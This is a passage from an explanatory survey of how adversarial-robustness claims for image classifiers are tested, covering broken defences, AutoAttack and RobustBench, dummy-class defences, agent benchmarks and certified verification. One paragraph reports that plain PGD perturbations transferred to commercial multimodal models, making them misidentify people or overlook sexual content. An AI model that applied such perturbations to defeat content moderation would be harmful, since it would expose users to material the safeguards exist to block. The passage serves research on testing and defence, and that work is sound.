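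Sabre, a defence by Alec Diallo and Paul Patras published at a leading security conference in 2024, filters an image's frequencies and reconstructs the image before classification. Nicholas Carlini found that a bug in its evaluation code was masking the gradients, and correcting one line reduced robust accuracy to 0%. The developers then added a new component to the defence, but its code had a second bug. Changing one more line reduced accuracy to below that of the baseline.

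### Diffusion-based purification

A purifier is meant to remove the adversarial change from an image before it reaches the classifier. The leading kind uses a diffusion model, a neural network trained to turn noise into realistic images by removing a little noise at a time. The purifier adds random noise to the input, ideally enough to mask the adversarial change but not the picture, and then runs the network repeatedly to remove the noise.

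DiffPure, the best-known example, had a reported robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). That figure depended on gradients that were hard to compute because backpropagation has to keep intermediate results from every run of the denoising network. Dozens of runs can need more memory than the hardware has.

Early tests therefore took shortcuts. Many used BPDA, which computes gradients as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. DiffPure's developers used the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards through the denoising process instead of storing the intermediate results. The method is exact in theory, but errors in the numerical solver can distort the gradient.

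In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) replaced these shortcuts with ordinary backpropagation. When the full purifier needed too much memory for this, they computed gradients through a shorter version that removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. DISCO repairs images without a diffusion model.

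| Defence | Attack using BPDA | Attack using backpropagation through the purifier or its shorter version |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DISCO | 47.18% | 0.00% |

With the adjoint method, the same kind of attack had left DiffPure at 74.38%, so the choice of gradient accounts for a difference of more than 27 points. The adjoint method also overstated the robustness of SODEF, a defence that doesn't use diffusion. The underlying classifier had a robust accuracy of 53.69% alone and 57.76% with SODEF, so the defence seemed to help. With gradients from full backpropagation, the accuracy with SODEF fell to 49.28%.

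BPDA does badly against diffusion purifiers because they aren't close to the identity function. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared how purifiers change clean images and found that blurring and JPEG compression largely preserve the input, while diffusion purifiers make stronger structured changes. So BPDA's approximation, which worked well on the defences of 2018, is a poor test of these later ones.

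*ADBM* (2024) avoids the shorter version by recomputing intermediate results when needed instead of storing them, which takes a lot of computation but gives the full gradient. In its tests, DiffPure's accuracy under attack was between 41% and 46%, depending on how the denoising ran. This is close to Lee and Kim's result.

Randomness may explain some of the remaining robustness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the purifier's random choices as well as its weights. It concluded that these purifiers evade attacks mainly through randomness and cannot remove the adversarial change.

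The usual remedy, averaging gradients over many random runs, may not be enough. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that averaging over all the runs makes the attack ineffective, and concentrates instead on the vulnerable purifications. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) argues that the attack works more on the diffusion model that purifies the image than on the classifier. The diffusion model is itself a neural network, and a gradient-based attack can steer it into producing adversarial images.

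Both papers also object to tests that purify each image only once. An attacker whose image fails can often submit it again and get a new random result. One of the thirteen defences, a generative classifier, misclassified even unmodified images on 5% to 10% of runs. At a 5% error rate, someone who submitted the same image 50 times would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one error. *DiffBreak* reports that diffusion purification collapses when a test accounts for both randomness and resubmission.

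A second attack from the same paper makes smooth, low-frequency changes and limits them by how similar the images look, instead of by the L∞ or L2 budget of the usual threat model. *TARO* (2026) reports that a version of DiffPure had 0.0% accuracy under this attack, while TARO's own purifier remained substantially more robust. But the attack was designed for earlier purifiers, so this result is weaker evidence for TARO than robustness to an attack designed for its own procedure would be.

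### The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence

"Ensemble Everything Everywhere", a 2024 defence by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, uses both randomness and voting. It makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. It withstood strong standard attacks. Attacks on it also produced image changes that looked like the target class, which many researchers take as a sign of real robustness.

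Jie Zhang and colleagues re-evaluated it later that year. They found that the randomness and the method of combining predictions severely masked the gradients. Standard adaptive techniques lowered robust accuracy at 8/255 from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. Observing that changes resemble the target class is therefore a poor substitute for attacking the whole system.

Ensembles have a bad record more generally. Three of the thirteen defences from 2020 combined several networks, and none kept more than 5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. One, EMPIR, took a majority vote among three networks with different numerical precision. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities and ran PGD on the result. The average isn't quite the right objective, since the attacker needs to fool only two of the three networks, but the attack still cut accuracy to 1.5%.

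### What has survived

Adversarial training is the main defence that has held up against stronger attacks. Both of the ICLR 2018 claims that withstood later testing concerned forms of it. Three years of better attacks lowered the robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's team only from 45.8% to 44.28%.

Adversarial training adds nothing to the system at test time. The attacker faces an ordinary network, so a standard attack already optimises the quantity that decides the label. The defender has also trained the network against that kind of attack.

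Adding another defence to adversarial training can undo this benefit. k-Winners-Take-All sets all but the largest outputs in each layer to zero, so the logits jump when the input changes slightly. Combined with adversarial training, it had 0.16% robust accuracy. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, had 32% when combined with adversarial training, compared with over 40% for the same network with adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the attack used during ME-Net's training was too weak to find the worst changes, so the network did not learn to resist them.

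Adversarial training with seven attack steps per image takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training. It also lowers accuracy on unmodified images. The network from Mądry's team labelled 87.14% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the best ordinary networks reached about 95%. About half of the images that the team's network labelled correctly still had adversarial examples within the budget.

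The protection also depends on the kind of change used in training. Talluri cites a 2023 benchmark by Dai and others that tested 16 models with nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. When scored only on the most damaging attack, the models did worse than random guessing. The strength of the strongest attacks partly explains this result, but it is still a reason not to treat robustness to one norm as robustness in general.

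### Are the attackers realistic?

Critics of this work object that real attackers don't know a defence's weights and can't run thousands of gradient steps through it. This objection is fair for some applications. An attacker may also have easier options than an invisible change, such as putting a sticker on a road sign.

The developers of all thirteen defences had claimed robustness to white-box attacks, and the re-evaluations kept to the threat models they had chosen. A defence that works only when its details stay secret may still be useful, provided its developers say so. Carlini and Wagner did count the dropout detector as a success against white-box attackers, because even with full knowledge of the detector, their attack was nearly as hard as a black-box one.

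Attackers can also succeed with much less knowledge. Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training data in half and trained a network on each half, then defended both networks by retraining them with an extra class for adversarial images. Attacks designed on one network fooled the other 98% of the time. The defence raised the mean L2 change to the images only from 5.1 to 5.3.

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, ran plain PGD on publicly available image models and gave the altered images to commercial systems whose weights and architecture they didn't know, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In hundreds of attempts to make the systems misidentify people or overlook sexual content, the attacks succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time, depending on the system and the task. Small changes matter here because users see an ordinary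 picture and have no reason to doubt the answer. The study weakens the claim that such attacks need unrealistic access, though it doesn't show that they would beat a strong defence.

Another objection is that each attack is tailored to one defence. A skilled attacker may, with enough effort, find a flaw in one implementation, but that is little evidence against the idea behind it. Tramèr and colleagues partly agree. They don't claim that the techniques they broke are worthless, and they found that ME-Net's training method had made its classifier modestly robust even without the reconstruction step.

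They reply that a claim of robustness needs a strong adaptive test, whoever runs it. A fixed list of attacks can't provide one, because it is always possible to build a defence that stops a given attack without being robust. Rounding pixel values, for example, stops plain PGD. The new attacks were also consistently simpler than the developers' own, so most of the work was in understanding the defence.

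### Can the redesign be automated?

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues argued that no automated tool could evaluate every defence properly. AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, had been run on four of the thirteen defences they studied. On two of those four it succeeded only partly, while their own attacks succeeded completely. It also can't be applied directly to many detectors. Newer tools such as Talluri's AUTO-ART choose among more than 50 existing attacks, which is different from writing a new objective.

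AI agents can write code, so they could in principle redesign the attack for each defence on their own. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests this on 51 implementations of published defences and 24 textbook versions from a course on evaluating robustness. An agent receives the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images that fool the defence. The attack succeeds if it cuts the defence's accuracy to less than half of what it was on the unaltered images.

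| Attacker | Published implementations broken | Textbook versions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Best combination of agents | 37% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |

The two Claude models did almost equally well on the textbook versions, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the published ones. Success on the textbook versions was therefore a poor predictor of success on research code.

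An earlier version of the benchmark paper shows where agents got stuck. It split the task into four steps, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the published defences at the time, completed them as follows:

1. It got 31 of the 51 defences to run as a function from an image to class scores.
2. It made 22 of them differentiable.
3. It got a working FGSM attack on 13.
4. It got a working PGD attack on 11.

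Many of the failures were therefore ordinary software problems. No model in that version broke any of the 16 defences written for an old release of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that the release didn't have. Other failures were closer to the difficulties of adaptive attacks. In one case, an agent replaced a non-differentiable step with a made-up gradient that summed the pixel values. The code ran without errors, but the gradient gave the attack no useful direction.

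Even a perfect agent might not reach a 100% success rate, because some defences may be robust. The adversarially trained network from Mądry's team would count as unbroken because its accuracy under attack, 44.28%, is above 43.57%, half its clean accuracy. An agent can also meet the threshold by lowering a defence's accuracy from 60% to 40%, even if a better attack would reduce it to zero.

These results come from models available by mid-2025. Agents have since become much better at long programming tasks, so the 37% is not an estimate of what they can do now. Developers could use such agents to look for attacks that break a defence before publishing it, because successful attacks are easy to check.

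## What does a standard attack suite such as AutoAttack establish?

Redesigning an attack for each defence takes expert work, and the result depends on who does it. A standard suite runs the same attacks with the same settings on every model. This makes scores comparable between models, but each score is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The bound seems to be tight for ordinary adversarially trained networks, but it can be tens of percentage points too high for defences that add a new component to the network.

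### Scores that couldn't be compared

Before 2020, the developers of a defence usually chose the attack and its loss, step size and number of steps. Each choice could change the measured robust accuracy by several points, and a bad one could change it by 25 or more. A model reported at 60% might therefore have been less robust than one reported at 50%. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow published guidelines could get the evaluation wrong. They blamed the lack of a protocol that worked without being retuned for each defence.

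*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes other problems with earlier attempts at a common test. Competitions in 2017 and 2018 had deadlines, so they covered only the defences available at the time. The DEEPSEC platform averaged results over several attacks, although an attacker needs only one that works. The website RobustML collected outside evaluations of published defences but ran no attacks of its own, and too few people submitted evaluations.

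### Four attacks and one score

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, runs four attacks in sequence:

1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, for one run of 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, for 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
3. The targeted version of FAB, for 100 steps per class on the same nine classes.
4. Square Attack, for one run of 5,000 queries.

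The tester supplies the model, the images and the budget, and has nothing to tune. Each of the four attacks runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Such an image has withstood 1,900 gradient-based steps and 5,000 queries, a moderate amount of computation similar to what developers had been using on average.

The four attacks have different weaknesses. The table shows some of Croce and Hein's results for the accuracy that remained when each attack ran alone.

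| Model | Reported by developers | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's network, CIFAR-10 | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial interpolation, CIFAR-10 | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
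| Jacobian regularisation, CIFAR-10 | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, CIFAR-10 | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Mądry's network, MNIST | 89.62% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

FAB found no adversarial examples against k-Winners-Take-All, whose clean accuracy is 79.28%. That defence makes the logits change abruptly, which makes FAB's estimate of the decision boundary unreliable. Square Attack did best because it needs no gradient. Against Jacobian regularisation the order was reversed, and Square Attack was by far the weakest of the four attacks. The targeted DLR attack was the most dependable, since it was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four, while each of the others trailed by at least 59 points on some model.

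Combining the attacks image by image also helps when several of them work. On the bilateral network, the best single attack reduced accuracy to 29.10%, and all four together reduced it to 26.93%, because the other attacks broke some images that the best one did not.

### The re-evaluation of 2020

Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models from 35 papers, most from leading conferences. Of these models, 49 were deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same image. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the published figure for 48 of the 49. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. In the paper's main results, the median drop was about four points. Some developers had used only part of the test set, so chance may explain a few of the smallest differences.

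The largest drop in those results was on MNIST, where one model fell from a reported 64.25% to 0%. The largest drop on CIFAR-10 was 39.97 points, for the bilateral network in the table. Bilateral adversarial training uses single-step examples from random starting points, which had seemed to prevent gradient masking. The network has some robustness, but much less than its developers believed.

The one exception was a model with 52.84% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The model's developers had reported 52.81% using PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

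The corrected scores also changed the ranking. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, the five highest claimed robust accuracies ranged from 58.6% to 68.7%. After correction, four of those five models ranked below Mądry's network, one of the oldest defences in the comparison. The fifth, trained with extra unlabelled images, fell only from 62.5% to 59.53%.

### RobustBench and its entry rules

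RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by robust accuracy, with AutoAttack as its standard test. Its organisers run the evaluation themselves instead of accepting the developers' numbers. They require a public paper and a copy of the trained model, though they may list a model temporarily as unverified without one. They also exclude three types of classifier:

- **Classifiers with zero gradients**, such as those that round their inputs. A tester can attack these with BPDA, but has to choose a suitable substitute function for each defence, which is hard to standardise.
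- **Classifiers with random components.** Averaging gradients over many runs often works but isn't always enough. Robust accuracy also needs a different definition when the same image can get different labels.
- **Classifiers that run an optimisation loop on each input.** Computing gradients through the loop is difficult or very expensive.

Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may bias the leaderboard, but they preferred a reliable test to one open to every defence. They argue that uncertified defences of these types often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness.

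The table shows the leading entries in spring 2026. The entries for CIFAR-10 under the L∞ norm and for CIFAR-100 come from RobustBench, and the other two come from the project's documentation by Croce and colleagues.

| Images | Budget | Leading entry | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, trained with 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
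| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16, trained with 50 million synthetic images | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | MIMIR, using a Swin-L network | 78.62% | 59.68% |

For comparison, Mądry's network scores 44.04% on CIFAR-10, and an ordinary network scores 0% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 scores aren't directly comparable because the perturbation budget for ImageNet is half as large. Neither dataset's L∞ list had an entry newer than 2024, so later methods may do better.

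The list may understate how much clean accuracy a network loses when it is trained to be robust. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of 94.78%, only about one point above the leader's, but it is a much smaller WideResNet-28-10, and the leader's architecture might do considerably better with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (2026) criticises RobustBench for lacking non-robust baselines and reports that the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary networks is still substantial, especially on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100.

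### Entries that other attacks have lowered

RobustBench also records the lowest accuracy that any attack has produced on each model, and ranks models by that figure. For 16 of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 entries, another attack lowered accuracy further than AutoAttack did. The difference is 0.13 points or less for 11 of them, all of which were trained with variants of adversarial training and also tested by their developers with a stronger multi-target attack. For MixedNUTS, which combines two networks, the difference is 0.37 points.

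Mathematical proofs allow a stricter check on two models. One CIFAR-10 network has a proven robust accuracy of at least 32.24%, and AutoAttack leaves it at 32.64%, so the suite overstates its robustness by at most 0.4 points. For the MNIST network, the figures are 93.32% and 93.96%. Their developers trained both networks to be easy to verify, which may also make them easy to attack accurately.

AutoAttack has done worse against adversarially trained networks with added components. One such component, MeanSparse, suppresses small deviations of the network's internal features from their average. Another, SODEF, passes the features through a solver for differential equations. The table compares the network with and without each component.

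| Addition | Original network | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, another CIFAR-10 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| SODEF, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all four cases, the defended model had higher robust accuracy than the original network under AutoAttack, but a better attack reduced it to below the original network's. For MeanSparse, the better attack was Auto-PGD with BPDA. For SODEF, it was AutoAttack together with a transfer attack, in which the tester ran Auto-PGD on the original network and gave the resulting images to the defended one. The transfer attack doesn't require computing a gradient through the solver.

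The biggest correction, for k-Winners-Take-All, came from running Square Attack, one of AutoAttack's four attacks, 30 times instead of once, which lowered accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. Square Attack had already reduced accuracy by over 10 points more than the gradient-based attacks, a common sign of masked gradients. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points, but this doesn't help when all four attacks fail for the same reason.

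### Randomised defences and test-time optimisation

Croce and Hein adapted AutoAttack for randomised defences. They averaged 20 gradients at each step and made Square Attack keep a change only if it helped on average over 20 runs. They left out FAB because its examples lie so close to the boundary that a little randomness undoes them. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure in all nine tests, and by more than 10 points in seven. For the model JEM-10, it fell from 47.6% to 9.92% at 8/255.

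The adapted suite is therefore good at exposing weak defences, but a high score on it is weaker evidence of robustness, because twenty samples may be too few and the average may be the wrong thing to optimise. AutoAttack also sets the step size and the loss but uses whatever gradients the defence's code provides. In Lee and Kim's tests of DiffPure, the choice of gradient method alone changed the measured accuracy by more than 27 points.

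Defences that optimise at test time similarly take a lot of computation to attack. If a defence adjusts each image over 100 steps before classifying it, computing one gradient requires backpropagation through all 100. AutoAttack's 1,900 gradient-based steps therefore require 190,000 steps of the defence for every image that stays correctly classified throughout. Testers are tempted to approximate the gradient or shorten the attack, and either can raise the measured robustness.

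### Defences with dummy classes

A network can satisfy all three of RobustBench's technical rules and still defeat AutoAttack. In 2024, Yanyun Wang and others proposed a form of adversarial training that adds a dummy class for each real class, so a classifier for K classes has 2K logits. The network learns to put a clean image of class y in class y and an adversarial version of it in dummy class y + K. At inference, the system converts y + K back to y, so either answer is correct.

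Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, explain why this misleads standard attacks. Those attacks try to reach

Z_y < max Zᵢ, over every i other than y.

To change the system's final label, an attacker actually needs

max(Z_y, Z_(y+K)) < max Zᵢ, over every i other than y and y + K.

Suppose that a few attack steps on a picture of a cat give logits of 3 for "cat", 5 for "spare cat" and 1 for "dog", with every other class lower. The first condition holds, so the attack has succeeded by its own criterion. But the system still outputs "cat", and a tester who checks the final label counts the image as robust. Training has also made the spare class the easiest to reach, so the attack keeps raising the logit that protects the image.

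DAWA pushes down both of the correct answers. It maximises

w × loss(y) + (1 − w) × loss(y + K), where w = 1 / (1 + exp(−c(Z_y − Z_(y+K)))).

Both losses are cross-entropy, computed on rescaled logits to limit rounding errors. The weight w shifts the attack towards whichever correct answer has the higher logit. With c = 2, which is close to the best value in Yu and colleagues' tests, w is about 0.02 for the cat, so nearly all the weight goes to lowering "spare cat". As the two logits get closer, w approaches 0.5 and the attack targets both answers.

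The table shows CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 for dummy classes combined with three kinds of adversarial training. The longer version of DAWA also targets individual wrong classes.

| Training method with dummy classes | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training (PGD) | 88.81% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| Consistency-AT | 89.51% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |
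| MART | 80.65% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |

AutoAttack overstated robust accuracy by at least 10 to 29 points and ranked the models incorrectly. The models with the highest and lowest scores under AutoAttack swapped places under DAWA. On CIFAR-100, the PGD-trained version scored 25.20% under AutoAttack and 10.55% under DAWA.

More computation wouldn't have fixed this. Against the PGD-trained model, three steps of DAWA did better than the whole of AutoAttack. A tester could probably repair much of the error by merging each pair of classes into a single score, max(Zᵢ, Z_(i+K)), before running the suite, since the standard condition would then be the right one. But Yu and colleagues found that DAWA was weaker with a hard switch between the two logits than with the smooth weight, so merging might still miss some adversarial examples. Merging would also require the tester to understand the defence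 first, which a fixed suite is supposed to make unnecessary.

### Does a fixed suite invite defences that are fitted to it?

Yu and colleagues describe dummy classes as strategically exploiting a known limitation of the standard tests, but their results don't show that anyone intended this. The defence's stated aim was to reduce the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, and training a classifier to put adversarial images in a spare class is a reasonable thing to try. Developers can exploit such a limitation without meaning to. A developer who tries twenty designs and publishes the one with the best AutoAttack score is selecting partly for robustness and partly for weaknesses that AutoAttack misses. The same selection happens across a field when reviewers look for a high position on one leaderboard.

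A fixed suite also becomes outdated as new attacks appear. Talluri cites an attack by Guo and others, designed for cases where one term of the loss dominates the gradient, that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. That count doesn't measure how large the differences were, and differences of a tenth of a point would hardly matter. RobustBench's organisers said in 2020 that they would replace AutoAttack if another parameter-free attack consistently beat it with similar compute. AutoAttack was still their standard test in spring 2026.

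Another objection concerns what the benchmark measures. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) grants that the benchmark is challenging but questions whether it is suitable. Croce and colleagues themselves call robustness to small L∞ or L2 changes necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in real use. This limits what the ranking can show, but an adaptive attack within the same budget would have the same limit.

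The main argument for a standard attack suite is that developers who chose their own attacks overstated robustness in nearly every paper that Croce and Hein checked. An automatic test would have caught most of the large errors and taken little effort to run. Adaptive attacks are stronger, but they take a long time and differ from one defence to the next, so they can't provide a common scale for comparing a hundred models. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not as a definitive one.

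That seems right, and problems arise when people treat the minimum as enough. RobustBench guards against this by inviting adaptive evaluations and ranking models by their lowest known score, but this works only if someone writes a stronger attack. The MeanSparse model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but ranks second instead of first because a BPDA attack lowered its score. For 82 of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 entries, AutoAttack's score is still the lowest on record, either because it is close to the model's true robustness or because nobody has tried hard enough to lower it.

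## Can robustness be proved instead of tested?

Robustness can be proved for some networks. Proofs give a lower bound on robust accuracy, and attacks give an upper bound. The gap between the bounds can be less than one percentage point, but usually only for networks trained to be easy to verify. For an ordinary adversarially trained network, the proved lower bound may be close to zero.

### Bracketing the true value

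Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network provably classifies correctly under every change within the budget. The table gives lower and upper bounds on the robust accuracy of three CIFAR-10 networks at an L∞ budget of 8/255. The figures for the MTL-IBP network come from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), and those for the other two come from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026).

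| Training method | Clean accuracy | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 73.55% | about 0% | 41.99% |
| AD-CERT, a certified method | 53.69% | 35.84% | 36.69% |
| MTL-IBP, an older certified method | 57.19% | 35.49% | 36.83% |

AutoAttack provides the upper bounds for the adversarially trained and AD-CERT networks. For the MTL-IBP network, both bounds come from a verifier that searches until it finds a proof or a counterexample. The verifier ran out of time on 134 of the 10,000 test images, leaving only those undecided.

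The lower bound for the adversarially trained network is rough. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier proved nothing about any of the first ten test images. Proofs alone therefore can't show whether this network is more robust than the AD-CERT one. It probably is, because AutoAttack's scores for adversarially trained networks have been reliable.

Even for certified methods, the bounds on robust accuracy can be too far apart to show which of two networks is more robust. At the smaller budget of 2/255, an MTL-IBP network with 83.54% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy between 66.04% and 72.62%. For a wider version of the same network, with 85.37% clean accuracy, the verifier timed out on 14.33% of the images, so its robust accuracy is only known to be between 60.28% and 74.61%.

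### How a verifier works

Take a network with a single input, which an attacker may change by any amount t between −1 and 1. Two hidden neurons compute a = ReLU(t) and b = ReLU(−t), and the margin is

m = 1.5 − a − b.

At most one of the neurons is active at a time, so a + b equals the size of t. The margin therefore never drops below 0.5, which means the network is robust. A verifier has to prove this without trying every t, and there are three common ways to do it.

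**Interval bound propagation** tracks only the lowest and highest value of each neuron. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so the margin is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is correct but too loose to prove robustness, because it assumes both neurons can be 1 at once.

**Linear bound propagation** bounds each neuron's output above and below by linear functions of the input. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, so a ≤ (1 + t)/2 and b ≤ (1 − t)/2. Adding these bounds cancels t, so a + b ≤ 1 and m ≥ 0.5, which completes the proof.

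**Exact verification** splits the problem into cases according to which neurons are on. The network is linear within each case, so its lowest margin is easy to compute. If t ≥ 0, then b = 0 and m = 1.5 − t. If t ≤ 0, then a = 0 and m = 1.5 + t. The lowest margin is 0.5 in both cases.

A network with k neurons that could be either on or off has up to 2ᵏ cases, so modern verifiers use branch and bound, which splits cases only when necessary. The verifier computes linear bounds, and if they are too loose, it splits on one neuron and bounds each half separately. It stops when every remaining case has a positive margin or when it finds a real counterexample. Most verifiers run an attack such as PGD first, since a counterexample makes further work unnecessary.

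### What verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Some problems concern small networks for tasks other than vision, such as the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs and 300 neurons each. Some of the collision-avoidance problems originally took days or never finished, but α,β-CROWN solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds each.

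The table shows its results on some of the image benchmarks.

| Networks | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 on ImageNet, 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNets on CIFAR-100, up to 3.8 million parameters | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, up to 76,000 parameters | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Certified networks on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
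| Traffic-sign networks with binary weights | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The people who proposed the benchmarks chose the problems, often leaving out easy ones, so these shares aren't certified accuracies. The VGG-16 result is also less impressive than the network's size suggests, because some of its problems let the attacker change only one pixel. The transformers have two or three layers and about 60% clean accuracy, and the attacker's budget is only 1/255. A network's size is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to verify, since the budget, the type of neuron and the training method matter at least as much.

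### Training a network to be verifiable

Certified training lowers an upper bound on the loss over every permitted change, whereas adversarial training lowers the loss on changes that an attack finds. The upper bound is usually calculated using interval bounds, which are loose on an ordinary network, but training can adjust the weights to tighten them. Linear bounds are tighter to begin with, but networks trained with them generally do worse. Melis and colleagues cite a study that attributes this to the training objective, which is less continuous and harder to optimise with the tighter bounds.

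Newer methods combine the two kinds of training. AD-CERT trains a network to give the same probabilities under attack as an adversarially trained teacher gives on clean images. It also adds an interval-bound loss to keep the network verifiable. The teacher was the adversarially trained network in the first table. The certified network's certified accuracy was nearly 36 points higher than the teacher's, but its clean accuracy was almost 20 points lower.

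Progress at 8/255 has been slow. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, plain interval training, a method from 2018, reaches 35.28% certified accuracy, only about half a percentage point below AD-CERT. SortNet, whose architecture limits how fast the outputs can change, reaches 40.39%. The leading network on RobustBench keeps 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same perturbation size. Unless that score is badly wrong, getting a proof means accepting a much less robust network.

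Each proof holds for its own test image, but the certified average over the test set somewhat overstates what to expect on new images. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that researchers commonly choose their training settings by looking at results on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues chose settings with separate validation images, and the results were worse for every method.

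### When a proof is wrong

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. A wrong counterexample is easy to detect by running the network on it, but nobody can check a claimed proof that way. In VNN-COMP 2023, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every problem in the vision transformer benchmark, and the organisers later found these results unsound. In 2026, another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while no other verifier reported more than 123. ACT's results may be correct, but the benchmark has no known answers to check them against.

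Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built a test with known answers by training small networks to misclassify particular inputs. Their training loss has two parts:

1. One part makes the network misclassify a chosen point near the edge of the allowed region, but only by a small margin.
2. The other is adversarial training, which makes the network classify everything else in the region correctly. It reuses the attacks from up to 300 recent rounds of training, because otherwise fixing one error tends to bring back another.

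Researchers deliberately hid counterexamples in small networks and kept only those that both AutoAttack and a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each failed to find. This left 206 counterexamples in 26 networks. In one network, they lay on average 0.00026 from the nearest correctly classified point in the L∞ norm, so the regions of error were tiny. These results show that five million gradient steps can miss an adversarial example that exists. They don't show how often strong attacks miss errors in ordinary networks, because these networks have at most 75 inputs and their errors were hidden on purpose.

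Three verifiers reported proofs of robustness in cases where Zhou and colleagues had planted a counterexample. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did so because they shared a software library that treated the windows of an average-pooling layer as if they never overlapped. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. The 2023 version of Marabou reported false proofs for 90% of the planted cases on one transformer and 100% on another, and the cause remains unknown.

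Rounding is a subtler problem. Many verifiers model the network using exact real numbers, but it runs in floating-point arithmetic, so the label of an input very close to the boundary can depend on the software that runs the network. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, agreement between independently written verifiers is the best evidence that a proof is correct.

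### Randomised smoothing

In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter replaced the network f with a new classifier g instead of analysing f layer by layer. To classify an image, g makes many copies of it, adds Gaussian noise to each, runs f on the noisy copies and returns the most common label.

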